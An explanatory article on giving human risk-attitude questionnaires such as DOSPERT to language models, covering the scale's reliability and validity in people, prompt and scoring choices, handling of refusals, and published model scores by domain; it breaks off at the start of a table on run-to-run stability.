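# Human risk-attitude questionnaires such as DOSPERT applied to language models: validity, limits and what the scores mean

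## What do risk-attitude questionnaires measure in people, and how well?

Psychologists use risk-attitude questionnaires to estimate how willing a person is to take risks. Respondents rate their own likelihood of, say, betting a day's income at the races or riding a motorcycle without a helmet, and a researcher combines the ratings into a score. One of the best-known questionnaires is the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT), which dates from 2002 and covers ethical, financial, health and safety, recreational and social risks. Researchers now also give such questionnaires to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and score the answers much as they would score a person's.

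A language model's risk-attitude score is hard to interpret without knowing what the score means for a person. People's answers to these questionnaires are fairly consistent, and in most domains they agree with what the same people report having done. They agree much less with what people do when a psychologist offers them a gamble for real money.

### The construction of DOSPERT

The idea of a risk attitude draws heavily on economics. In expected utility theory, a person assigns a utility u(x) to each sum of money x and picks the option with the highest average utility. Economists call a person risk-averse if their utility curve flattens as the sums grow. Such a person will take a sure $8 over a 50% chance of $16, even though the gamble is also worth $8 on average. A common measure of risk attitude, −u″(x)/u′(x), shows how sharply the curve bends.

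This index has done badly as a personality trait. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, point out that different ways of eliciting the curve classify the same person differently, and that people who avoid risk in one part of life often accept it in another. Managers, for example, treat the company's money differently from their own. The questionnaire then in use, Kogan and Wallach's Choice Dilemmas (1964), nevertheless combined answers to twelve dilemmas from different parts of life into a single score.

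Weber and colleagues wrote questions about separate areas of life and scored each area separately. They began with 101 risky activities in the five domains. At Ohio State University, 560 undergraduates rated how likely they were to engage in each activity, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). The researchers kept the ten items in each domain whose ratings correlated best with the rest of that domain. They then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. The financial items split into gambling and investing. In a later sample of 357 students, the two scores correlated at only 0.33, so willingness to bet on poker is a poor guide to willingness to buy speculative shares. That later study produced the published 40-item scale.

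Some of the original DOSPERT items suited American students better than anyone else. Blais and Weber (2006) rewrote them in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*. Disagreeing with one's father became disagreeing with an authority figure, and plagiarising a term paper became passing off somebody else's work as one's own. They tested 48 items on 372 English speakers and 394 French speakers, cut the list to 30, and expanded the response scale from five points to seven.

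| Version | Items | Items per domain | Answers | Domain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002, development form | 50 | 10 | 1 to 5 | average, 1 to 5 |
| 2002, published scale | 40 | 8 (financial: 4 gambling, 4 investment) | 1 to 5 | average, 1 to 5 |
| 2006, revision | 30 | 6 (financial: 3 gambling, 3 investment) | 1 to 7 | sum, 6 to 42 |

The differences matter because these forms share a name, and studies of language models do not all use the same one. A 4 means "likely" on the five-point form, which Weber (2003) issued in *DOSPERT* as an update of the 40-item scale, but "not sure" on the seven-point form. A reader who wants to compare raw averages has to rescale them first, although the items will still differ. For instance, (x − 1)/(n − 1), for an answer x on an n-point scale, turns the first 4 into 0.75 and the second into 0.5.

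*Contextual modulation of preferred social distance during the Covid-19 pandemic* (Fini, Tummolini and Borghi, 2021) reproduces all 30 items of the 2006 version of DOSPERT. "Betting a day's income at the horse races" is a gambling item, "Piloting a small plane" a recreational one, and "Not returning a wallet you found that contains $200" an ethical one. The social risks are milder, such as moving to a city far from one's extended family. Many of the items presuppose a body, relatives or an income. Respondents answer each item on a Likert scale that runs from "extremely unlikely" through "not sure" to "extremely likely". Few people have faced all of these situations, so the instructions tell respondents to answer as if they had. Blais and Weber think that respondents do imagine themselves in each situation, free to take the risk or not.

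Every DOSPERT item is forward-keyed, meaning that a higher answer counts as more risk-taking. A reverse-keyed item is scored the other way. For example, a person who gives a 7 to "I always wear a seat belt" is showing caution, so the scorer changes the 7 to a 1 before adding it in. Because DOSPERT has no such items, a respondent who gives the same answer to every question still receives an ordinary-looking score. Weller, Ceschi and Randolph (2015), in *Decision-making competence predicts domain-specific risk attitudes*, removed 67 people from an Italian sample of 921 for answering this way, treating it as a sign of carelessness. With language models, the lack of reverse-keyed items makes it hard to distinguish a risk attitude from a habit of answering high or low.

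Some questionnaires cover only financial risk. The Grable and Lytton scale, published in 1999 for use in financial planning, has 13 multiple-choice questions about investments, windfalls and game-show gambles. The total score is an estimate of how much financial risk a client will tolerate.

### Three ratings and a regression

A person may shun an activity because it looks dangerous or because it looks pointless. Another may see only a little danger in it and dislike even that much. To tell these cases apart, DOSPERT in its original design has respondents rate each activity on its risk and its benefits as well as on their likelihood of doing it. On Weber's 2003 form the perceived-risk ratings run from "not at all risky" to "extremely risky" and the expected-benefit ratings from "no benefits at all" to "great benefits", both on five points. The researcher then fits an equation to each respondent's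 answers:

likelihood = a × expected benefit + b × perceived risk + c

The weight a expresses how strongly benefits attract this person, and c is a baseline. The weight b is the perceived-risk attitude, which is negative if perceived danger puts the person off and positive if it attracts them. The form of the equation comes from finance, where analysts weigh an investment's expected return against its variance. The psychological version replaces the variance with the risk the respondent perceives.

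An invented example shows how the equation can separate how risky people think an activity is from how much they dislike risk. Ana and Ben both rate their likelihood of taking a skydiving class at 2 out of 7, "moderately unlikely". Both expect a benefit of 4, and both have a = 0.5 and c = 3. Ana rates the risk at 6 but dislikes risk only moderately, with b = −0.5, so her likelihood is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 + 3 = 2. Ben rates the risk at 3 but dislikes risk twice as much, with b = −1, so his likelihood is 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 3 + 3 = 2. If accident statistics lowered both their risk ratings to 2, Ana's likelihood would rise to 4 and Ben's only to 3. This difference matters to someone who wants to change their minds, even if it doesn't matter for predicting whether they will sign up.

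These weights have to be estimated from a respondent's ratings of many activities. Weber and colleagues did this for each of about 120 students, who rated the 50 items on likelihood, benefit and risk. Benefit and risk together accounted for 52% of the variance in an average student's likelihood ratings. On likelihood alone, no student was risk-averse in all five domains, and only four were risk-seeking in all five. Attitudes toward perceived risk were far more uniform. Of 116 students, 99 were averse to perceived risk in at least one domain and drawn to it in none. So most students who appeared risk-seeking from their likelihood ratings thought the activity was fairly safe or very rewarding.

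The data are correlational, so the students may have judged an activity safe because they already wanted to do it. Consistent with this, students tended to give lower risk ratings to activities they rated as more beneficial (average r = −0.46), though in most real settings larger benefits come with larger risks. Also, although b was nearly always negative or near zero, its size in one domain did not correlate with its size in another, so Weber and colleagues doubted that it would make an informative trait.

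The 2006 study did not collect benefit ratings because of a lack of time. Even with them, six items per domain would provide very little data for estimating three coefficients per person. The scale's official page, *DoSpeRT*, now lists the older procedure as "no longer recommended". It advises researchers to collect only the likelihood ratings and to separate a general tendency from domain tendencies statistically. A score produced this way measures stated willingness, so Ana and Ben get the same score.

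### Reliability

Reliability is how consistently an instrument measures whatever it measures. It says nothing about whether that thing is a risk attitude. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of items k and their average correlation r:

alpha = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Six items with an average correlation of 0.29 give an alpha of 6 × 0.29 / (1 + 5 × 0.29), or 0.71, just above the conventional minimum of 0.70. But alpha grows with the length of the scale, so a long questionnaire can have a high alpha even if its items are only weakly correlated on average. Weber and colleagues report an alpha of 0.88 for all 40 items together, which by the same formula implies an average correlation between items of only about 0.15.

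The figures below give the likelihood scores by domain. The 2006 alphas come from Blais and Weber's English-speaking respondents. The other figures come from Weber and colleagues, who had 121 students repeat the scale after a month, report how often they had recently done various risky things, and play a card game for real money.

| Domain | Alpha, 40 items (2002) | Alpha, 30 items (2006) | Retest after a month | Correlation with reported past behaviour | Correlation with card game |
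|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Health and safety | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Recreational | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Ethical | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Social | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.09 (not significant) |

The alphas are respectable, but the retest correlations vary more across domains. The lowest, 0.44, was for the financial domain, which is the closest to the lotteries economists use. The students had answered a longer, 101-item form the first time, which may have lowered this correlation somewhat. The researchers later revised the financial items.

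Alpha also varies between samples. In Blais and Weber's French-speaking sample, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.82 across the subscales, with social and health and safety risks well below the conventional threshold. Among the 804 Italians in Weller and colleagues' analysis, it ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. Shou and Olney examined this variation between studies in their 2020 meta-analysis of DOSPERT's reliability. Because alpha describes the answers of a particular group, a good alpha in people does not guarantee that the scale will be reliable for a new kind of respondent.

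### Validity

Validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended trait. Psychologists collect several kinds of this evidence.

Content validity is the extent to which a questionnaire's items cover the trait and leave out other things. DOSPERT's developers drew their activities from the research literature on risk-taking and aimed to cover situations that young adults in Western countries face. Some items were poor choices. The 50-item form included buying government bonds and travelling on a commercial airliner, and Weber's 2003 form still has an item on putting 5% of one's income into a "dependable and conservative stock". A careful saver would answer "very likely", which would raise their score for financial risk-taking. The 30-item version dropped that item.

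Structural validity is the extent to which answers group together as the theory predicts. The evidence supports DOSPERT's domains reasonably well. *DOSPERT+M* added medical risks to the scale, surveyed 344 people in the United States, and largely recovered the expected groups. The ethical and health domains have always overlapped, however. Students answered the item on buying illegal drugs as though it concerned their health, and in the 40-item version the two domain scores correlated at 0.61.

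The harder dispute is whether a general willingness to take risks underlies all the domains. Highhouse, Nye and colleagues (2017), in *Structure of the Dospert*, found evidence for a general factor alongside the specific ones. Reeck, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond money*, tested the same idea on 304 adults who took the 40-item version. A model with only domain factors fitted the answers poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.56 (1 is perfect, and researchers usually want at least 0.90). Adding a general factor raised the index to 0.87, and further adjustments based on the data brought it to 0.92.

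That is a large improvement, but the domain-only model was a weaker baseline than it appears. The two models' degrees of freedom, 740 and 734, imply that it treated the six domains as unrelated. Its poorer fit shows that people who are more willing to take risks in one domain tend to be more willing in others. A single underlying attitude would produce that pattern, but so would other things, such as a tendency to choose answers near the upper or lower end of the response scale.

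Blais and Weber found that 87% of the variation in risk-taking scores lay within people, from one domain to the next, about seven times as much as lay between people. By the published means and variances, about half of this within-person variation comes from differences between domains that people share. For example, people are generally readier to take social risks than ethical ones, with average scores of 32.6 and 16.9 on a scale from 6 to 42. When these shared differences are removed, the ratio falls to roughly two to one. People can therefore keep roughly the same rank as risk-takers across domains even when their scores vary widely, so the finding is compatible with a general tendency to take risks. A researcher who reports only a total score captures that general tendency but not the differences between domains.

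Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same or a closely related trait. Recreational risk-taking correlated at 0.56 with thrill and adventure seeking, one part of a standard sensation-seeking scale, and ethical risk-taking at 0.53 with disinhibition, another part of it. Weber and colleagues had a low opinion of the Choice Dilemmas and correctly predicted that no DOSPERT score would correlate significantly with them. Impression management, the wish to present oneself in a good light, correlated at −0.51 with ethical risk-taking and at −0.34 with health and safety risk-taking. This is a concern because some respondents may have shaded their answers. But people who care about their reputation may actually cheat less and drink less, and a questionnaire alone cannot show which explanation is right.

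For criterion validity, the scores must also correlate with something outside the questionnaire that they should predict. The correlations with reported past behaviour in the table above are high for ethical, health and recreational risks and low for financial and social ones. The low correlations are partly due to unreliable measures of behaviour, since the short lists of past financial and social behaviour had alphas of only 0.50 and 0.07. The high correlations should be discounted somewhat, because the same people answered the questionnaire and reported their past behaviour in the same session, and those who exaggerated in one may also have exaggerated in the other.

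Some studies have, however, related questionnaire scores to behaviour. Weller and colleagues cite studies in which people who did extreme sports scored high on recreational risk but no higher than others in the remaining domains, favourable attitudes to gambling risk went with excessive stock trading, and ethical risk-taking scores predicted dishonesty in a laboratory. The extreme-sports result is the most telling for a domain-specific scale, because such a scale should distinguish these people from others only in the recreational domain.

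### Self-reports and behavioural tasks

Behavioural tasks measure risk-taking from people's choices instead of their self-descriptions. In the simplest, a list of lotteries, the respondent repeatedly picks between a sure sum and a gamble. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, the respondent inflates a balloon on a screen. Each pump adds a little money, but any pump may burst the balloon and lose that balloon's money. The score is the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst. In the Columbia Card Task, the respondent turns over cards from a face-down array. Gain cards add points, while a loss card takes many away and ends the round. The score is the number of cards turned. One version gives feedback after every card, and another has the respondent state in advance how many to turn.

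People's answers to DOSPERT's financial items only slightly predict their choices between safe and risky payoffs. In a card game run by Weber and colleagues, students chose five times between a pile with constant, fairly low payoffs and a pile that might pay more or nothing, for sums between $3 and $20. The number of risky choices correlated with the financial score at 0.28, so the score explained about 8% of the variance. Correlations with the health, ethical and recreational scores were nearly as high, from 0.21 to 0.24.

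The test by Reeck and colleagues was more thorough. Each participant made 120 choices, such as a certain $5 against a 50% chance of $16, and the researchers paid out one choice at random to give everyone a reason to choose sincerely. From the choices they calculated a risk premium, which is how much more, on average, a gamble had to offer before the person found it as attractive as the sure sum. As expected, people with higher general risk-taking on DOSPERT had a lower premium, but the standardised coefficient was only −0.168. The coefficient for investment attitudes was −0.124 and not statistically significant. Both attitudes predicted the premium weakly, though Reeck and colleagues stress that the general attitude predicted it better. For 41 of the 304 participants the task yielded no premium, in some cases because they had taken the sure money every time.

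Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) made the largest of these comparisons in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*. They gave 1,507 participants a broad range of risk measures, including self-reports and behavioural tasks, and found that the self-reports agreed only weakly with the tasks. They also found a general component of risk preference that was stable when people took the measures again, so careless answers on the questionnaires do not explain the low agreement.

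Behavioural tasks are also imperfect measures of risk attitude, so a mismatch between behaviour and self-report doesn't show that the self-report is wrong. *The Effects of Age, Priming, and Working Memory on Decision-Making* (Wood, Black and Gilpin, 2016) compared younger and older adults on DOSPERT and on the Game of Dice Task, in which players bet on 18 throws of a die. They can bet on a single number for a large prize or on several numbers for a smaller one, and players who keep making the risky bets lose money. The older adults described themselves as more cautious but placed riskier bets. Once working memory was accounted for, the age gap in betting was no longer significant. Some of the older players may never have worked out which bets were risky. If so, their bets would reflect their arithmetic rather than their attitude to risk, and their description of themselves as cautious might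 be accurate.

Measurement noise also limits how strongly questionnaire scores can correlate with behavior. The correlation between two measures generally cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a financial score has a reliability of 0.44, the retest figure from 2002, and we assume a reliability of 0.50 for a five-choice card game, then even perfectly correlated underlying attitudes would produce a correlation of only about 0.47. The correlation of 0.28 looks stronger compared with that maximum than with 1. For a language model, a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 between its financial answers and its choices among gambles would match the human results. A much higher one would need some explanation, since human respondents have not shown it.

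## How is a questionnaire given to a language model and scored?

A researcher gives DOSPERT to a language model by putting the items in a prompt, then uses a program to convert the model's answers into numbers. The researcher must also make choices that don't arise with a human respondent, such as how random the answers should be and whether the model can see its earlier answers. Studies differ in these choices, and some do not report them.

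A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A single digit is usually one token. The model reads the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Chat models usually take a system message with general instructions, followed by a user message with the question. After a DOSPERT item, the next token should be a digit from 1 to 7. Until the program picks a token, the model's answer is a set of probabilities over those seven digits and all other tokens.

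### Writing the prompt

The researcher first chooses a version of the scale. Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models*, used 50 items, ten per domain, with five labelled answer options. That number of items matches the 2002 development form rather than the published scale. Two later studies used the 30-item version from 2006 with seven answer options: Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, and Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*.

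Two lists of the same 30 items can differ in wording. One social item is about choosing an enjoyable career over "a more secure one" in Kocielnik and colleagues' list, but "a more prestigious one" in Wang, Li and Chen's. Giving up a secure career is arguably riskier than giving up a prestigious one.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, took DOSPERT from Frey and colleagues' battery of risk measures. They kept the wording of the items and changed the instructions as little as possible so that they could compare the models with the people Frey and colleagues had tested.

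Most studies collect only the likelihood ratings. Wang, Li and Chen also asked, in a separate prompt, how risky each activity seemed. They did not ask about benefits, so their data are not enough for the regression that separates perceived risk from the attitude towards it.

The instructions usually cover the role the model should take and the form of its answer. Meyer and colleagues used a system message telling the model to act as a respondent and to output exactly one of the valid answers. Wang, Li and Chen wrote a single block of text containing the scale, a request for one number, the activity and the word "Answer:", in that order. This layout suits a base model, which continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions. Their prompt assigned no role, so it is unclear whether "you" means the model or an imagined person.

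The next choice is whether to use a fresh conversation for each item or one conversation for the whole questionnaire. People answer the items in sequence and remember their answers. A model with its earlier answers in context may repeat them or give later answers that are consistent with them, so the order of the items can matter. Fresh conversations prevent earlier answers from influencing later ones, but they are less like the way people take the questionnaire. Meyer and colleagues used fresh conversations as their standard condition and ran the items in sequence as a check. In a further condition, they inserted the recorded answers of each of Frey and colleagues' participants and read the model's probabilities for the next item. Those probabilities depend partly on the participant's answers, so they are less clearly a description of the model.

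Researchers also have to label and order the answers. Kocielnik and colleagues labelled all seven points, while Wang, Li and Chen labelled only the two ends. A likelihood scale can run in either direction, and comparing a model's answers on both versions can reveal a preference for particular numbers. Suppose a model answers 2 when 7 means "extremely likely" and again answers 2 when 7 means "extremely unlikely". The second answer is a 6 when converted back to the usual direction, so the model has expressed opposite attitudes by choosing the same number twice.

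A tendency to pick a particular letter can also distort scores on multiple-choice questions. One item of the Grable and Lytton scale offers (a) $1,000 in cash, (b) a 50% chance of $5,000, (c) a 25% chance of $10,000 and (d) a 5% chance of $100,000. A model that favoured the letter "a" regardless of the option's content would look cautious on this item.

### Reading the answer

Suppose a model gives the answers 1 to 7 the probabilities 0.50, 0.25, 0.10, 0.10, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01 on the item about betting a day's income at the races. A researcher who takes the most likely answer records a 1. Another might compute the expected score, which weights each answer by its probability:

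1 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.03 + 6 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.01 = 1.98

Kocielnik and colleagues use a third readout, the log-odds of the "likely" answers against the "unlikely" ones. They divide the total probability of 5, 6 and 7 by the total probability of 1, 2 and 3, ignoring the midpoint, and take the natural logarithm. In this example, the result is ln(0.05 / 0.85), or −2.83. A score of zero would mean that the two sides were equally probable.

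The table compares this item, A, with three other invented ones.

| Item | Probabilities of answers 1 to 7 | Most likely answer | Expected score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.25, 0.10, 0.10, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | 1.98 | −2.83 |
| B | 0.30, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 4.25 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.10, 0.85, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.98 | −4.58 |
| D | 0, 0.25, 0.60, 0.10, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 | 3 | 2.98 | −2.83 |

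The most likely answer does not show the rest of the distribution. It is 1 for both A and B, although B puts more than half its probability on 5, 6 and 7. The expected score does not show the spread, so A looks the same as C, where the model almost always answers 2. The log-odds do not show differences within each side of the scale. They are the same for A and D, which differ only in that D moves half the probability from "extremely unlikely" to the mildest form of "unlikely".

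Log-odds also magnify changes in probability near 0% and 100%. If we ignore the midpoint, raising the probability of a "likely" answer from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as raising it from 25% to 77%. Kocielnik and colleagues chose the measure partly because it has no ceiling, so it can register a strong effect that a seven-point scale would cut off. The measure helps detect small shifts inside a model, but many of those shifts would hardly ever change a written answer.

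All three readouts can come from a single pass through the model. Researchers can instead let the model write an answer and then read the text, but then the sampling settings matter. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token. At a higher temperature T, it draws a token at random after raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. Another setting, top-p, limits the draw to the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability.

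Wang, Li and Chen set the temperature to 0.7 and top-p to 0.9, asked each DOSPERT item ten times, and averaged the valid answers. For item A, this temperature would raise the probability of a 1 from 0.50 to 0.63. The top-p cut would then remove answers 5, 6 and 7, along with one of the equally likely answers 3 and 4. Over many repetitions, the average would be about 1.4, well below the model's expected score of 1.98. Repeated sampling therefore recovers the expected score only at temperature 1 with no top-p cut. Even then, the average of ten answers to item A would have a standard error of about 0.41.

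Free-text replies have to be turned into numbers. Wang, Li and Chen's program deletes any repetition of the scale, then looks for a digit from 1 to 7 in parentheses or standing alone. Such rules can misread replies. For example, a reply that repeats the item on investing 5% of one's income before answering it might be scored as a 5. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of error by labelling 2,070 replies to opinion questions by hand. Simple string matching classified 55% of them correctly, and a language model they had trained for the task classified 99% correctly.

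Constrained generation removes the need to extract an answer from free text. At each step, the program blocks every token that would not lead to a valid answer, so the model can only output one of the permitted numbers. Meyer and colleagues used this method at temperature zero for their 46 open-source models. They accessed the ten proprietary models through the companies' own interfaces and extracted the answers from the text.

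Researchers read the probabilities of the answer options before they began asking models to write their answers. *Look at the Text* (2024) traces this practice to models such as the original GPT-3, which followed instructions so poorly that their written replies were hard to interpret, so ranking the options by probability made more sense. Chat models, however, may begin with "Sure" or an explanation, and the probabilities of the digits at the first position may then have little to do with the answer that follows. Wang, Ma and colleagues compared the two methods on opinion questions and found that the answers differed in 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13% for the largest. Those models are now old, but it is still worth comparing the two methods on each new model.

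Models that reason before they answer are harder to score, because a probability measured before the reasoning starts may not match the answer the model gives afterwards. Wang, Li and Chen also observed that reasoning models sometimes gave a separate recommendation for each of several scenarios, or never reached a final answer. Meyer and colleagues ran their proprietary models on the risk instruments only with reasoning switched off.

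### Refusals and invalid answers

A model may decline to say how likely it is to have an affair or drive without a seat belt. DOSPERT has no option for declining, so the researcher needs a rule for handling refusals. Wang, Li and Chen repeated a DOSPERT question up to three times if no valid number appeared. This fills gaps, but it records only the occasions when the model complied. A model that refused an item 80% of the time would still produce a number within four attempts in 59% of cases, and the final score would not show how often it had refused. If the researcher instead leaves out refused items, and the refusals are concentrated among the ethical items, the score for that domain is based on the milder ones.

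Constrained generation hides all refusals because the program blocks the words needed to refuse. Refusals can also be hidden when a researcher reads only the probabilities of the digits and rescales them to sum to one. If the digits had a combined probability of 0.04, the rescaled figures would describe only that 4% and leave out what the model would normally write.

A simple remedy is to report the share of probability on valid answers before rescaling. Kocielnik and colleagues did so, and in their main experiments the median share was 1.00 for DOSPERT but 0.04 for their version of the Balloon Analogue Risk Task. Their balloon scores are therefore based on replies the models would rarely have given, whereas their DOSPERT scores reflect what the models would have written next.

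### Computing domain scores

Once each item has a score, the researcher combines the scores within each domain. Wang, Li and Chen averaged them, which gives a domain score from 1 to 7. Multiplying this average by six puts it on the same 6-to-42 scale as the sums that Blais and Weber reported for people.

Zeng and colleagues divided the sum of the answers by the highest possible sum, 50 for a domain and 250 for the whole questionnaire, and reported a percentage. Because the lowest answer is 1, a model that answers "extremely unlikely" to everything scores 20%. One that answers "not sure" throughout scores 60%, so a score of 50% is on the cautious side of the midpoint.

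Kocielnik and colleagues averaged the log-odds within each domain, combining gambling and investment into one financial score, and then averaged the five domain scores. A single item can dominate such an average. For example, if five items score −1 and one scores −10, the mean is −2.5. These scores also have no human equivalent, because a person gives one answer to each item and researchers can't see the probabilities behind it. They are better suited to comparing a model before and after a change, which is how the study used them.

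| | Zeng and colleagues | Wang, Li and Chen | Meyer and colleagues | Kocielnik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 12 | one base model and three fine-tuned variants | 56 | 4 |
| Version | 50 items | 30 items, likelihood and perceived risk | as in Frey and colleagues' battery | 30 items, likelihood only |
| Answer scale | 1 to 5, all labelled | 1 to 7, ends labelled | as in the original; also reversed | 1 to 7, all labelled |
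| Context | not reported | one item per prompt | fresh conversation per item; also in sequence | one item per pass, instructions repeated |
| Readout | not reported | sampled text | constrained text or, for proprietary models, extracted text; also probabilities | log-odds from answer probabilities |
| Temperature | not reported | 0.7 | 0 | has no effect |
| Repetitions | 5 questionnaires for six of the models | 10 per item | one per condition | 20 conditions, no repeated sampling |

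Zeng and colleagues used the same prompts for all models, which makes the comparison among them fairer. But they did not report some settings, so another researcher who got a different result could not tell whether it came from the model or the procedure.

### What counts as one respondent?

The number of repetitions in the table is not comparable to a number of participants. Twenty people who fill in a questionnaire differ in upbringing, income and temperament, and many statistical methods in psychology, including Cronbach's alpha, depend on such differences.

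Twenty runs of one model with one prompt are twenty draws from the same probabilities, so differences between runs are due to chance and don't reflect different attitudes to risk. If each item is asked in a separate conversation, the answers within a run are independent, and a researcher could shuffle each item's answers among the runs without losing any information. The correlations between items would therefore be close to zero, and so would Cronbach's alpha, even if the model's attitude to risk were stable. If the model answers all the items in one conversation, correlations may appear, but the model could produce them by copying its earlier answers.

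Repeated runs let a researcher estimate a model's average answer under a given prompt and test whether two models differ under that prompt. For item A at temperature 1, the standard error would be 0.29 after 20 runs and 0.03 after 2,000. Neither figure measures how the answers would change with a different prompt.

Repeated runs are also weak evidence of a stable character. Zeng and colleagues gave six of their models the questionnaire five times each to see whether the total stayed the same. But a total over many items stays steady even when the individual answers vary. If each of the 50 answers varied independently with a standard deviation of one point, the total would vary by only about 7 points out of 250, or 2.8%. At temperature zero, a model should give identical answers every time, so its perfect retest correlation would come from the settings.

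A second option is to treat each version of the prompt as the unit of analysis. For the Grable and Lytton scale, Wang, Li and Chen wrote five neutral wordings of the prompt and ran each 20 times. That gives 100 completed questionnaires per model, but a sample of only five for judging whether a result holds across wordings.

Kocielnik and colleagues counted each of 20 conditions as one replicate. The conditions combined four system prompts with variations in how the researchers altered the model's internal activations. Three of the prompts gave the model an irrelevant role, such as makeup artist or web developer. They did not resample the questionnaire items because variation among items mostly reflects how well the items agree with one another, and an alteration could shift the overall score by the same amount every time even if the items disagreed. Intervals computed over the conditions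 show how far a result holds across reasonable variations in the procedure, not across a population of respondents.

Persona prompts come closer to simulating different people. Zeng and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer as a farmer, a freelance artist and members of several ethnic groups. With enough personas, a researcher could compute alpha or run a factor analysis, because the answers would differ systematically between personas. But the results would describe how the model portrays different kinds of people, and Zeng and colleagues used the differences as evidence of stereotypes.

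Meyer and colleagues counted each model, in its default state, as one respondent. Researchers can then correlate items across models as they usually do across people, and compare the results directly with a human sample. This method needs many models, so it doesn't work for a study with four. Models are also less independent of one another than people are. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 are counted as two respondents, although one company built both, and including such related models may make the confidence intervals too narrow. A high alpha would show only that models which score higher on one item tend to score higher on the rest, not that any particular model has a risk attitude. Meyer and colleagues consider it an open question what an individual model is.

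## What scores have language models obtained?

Most language models have scored on the cautious side of DOSPERT, though their answers vary widely between domains. They typically answer that they would be very unlikely to cheat or smoke and fairly likely to move to a new city. On financial questionnaires they score near the middle, but telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person can change its score far more than switching to another model does. The scores below come from models released between 2023 and early 2025, and newer models have since superseded all of them.

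### DOSPERT scores by domain

Zeng and colleagues compared 12 models on the 50-item version of DOSPERT. They posted their results in November 2024 and published them in the Cognitive Science Society's 2025 conference proceedings. Wang, Li and Chen used DOSPERT only to compare a model with retrained versions of itself.

The table gives Zeng and colleagues' scores as percentages of the maximum, so the lowest possible score is 20 and the midpoint is 60.

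| Model | Social | Recreational | Financial | Health and safety | Ethical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64 | 52 | 36 | 20 | 20 | 38.4 |
| Gemma 2-9b | 52 | 54 | 48 | 22 | 20 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66 | 66 | 46 | 28 | 22 | 45.6 |
| Mistral-7b | 68 | 58 | 50 | 32 | 20 | 45.6 |
| GLM-4-9b | 62 | 70 | 48 | 28 | 22 | 46.0 |
| ERNIE 3.5 | 68 | 68 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 47.2 |
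| moonshot-v1 | 74 | 78 | 48 | 26 | 20 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68 | 78 | 60 | 32 | 22 | 52.0 |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | 70 | 74 | 52 | 46 | 28 | 54.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72 | 82 | 64 | 36 | 22 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 60 | 74 | 78 | 44 | 26 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2-3b | 68 | 80 | 80 | 52 | 26 | 61.2 |
| Average | 66.0 | 69.5 | 55.0 | 33.0 | 22.3 | 49.2 |

Zeng and colleagues print a total of 52.0 for Vicuna, but its five domain scores average 54.0, so the table uses that figure.

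The totals range from 38.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61.2 for Llama 3.2-3b, or average answers of 1.9 and 3.1 on the five-point scale. Llama is the only model above the midpoint. The two models differ by 44 points on financial risks, 32 on health and safety and 28 on recreation, but only 6 on ethics and 4 on social risks.

Like the models, people are more willing to take social risks than ethical ones, but the models' ethical scores are much closer to the bottom of the scale. On a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), the models average 0.03 on ethical risks, while Blais and Weber's English-speaking respondents averaged 0.30. On social risks, the models average 0.58 and the respondents 0.74. The respondents answered a different version of the questionnaire, with 30 items, so small differences between the two groups mean little, but the ethical gap is large.

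Zeng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training on financial data may explain Qwen's high financial score. The safe investments in the 50-item form and a tendency to choose high numbers may also have contributed. Meyer and colleagues regard models' apparent psychological profiles as largely an artefact of measurement.

The ethical scores show a floor effect, meaning that so many models scored at or near the minimum that the scale can hardly distinguish them. Five of the 12 models scored exactly 20, so they must have answered "extremely unlikely" (1) to all ten items. Four more scored 22, which requires an answer of 2 on one item and 1 on the rest. The scores of these nine models therefore differ by at most one step on one item. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at the floor for both ethics and health, so a more cautious successor could not score lower in either domain.

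Some of Zeng and colleagues' descriptions of individual answers are hard to reconcile with the scores they report. Llama scored 26 on ethics, which corresponds to a raw score of 13, three points above the minimum. They describe Llama as likely to cheat on an exam, and a single answer of "likely" would account for all three points. But they also say that Llama did not rate shoplifting or underreporting income as extremely unlikely, which would add more points. The descriptions may combine answers from several runs.

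### Stability over five runs

Zeng and colleagues gave six of the models the questionnaire five times each.

| Model | Lowest total | Median | Highest total | Standard deviation |
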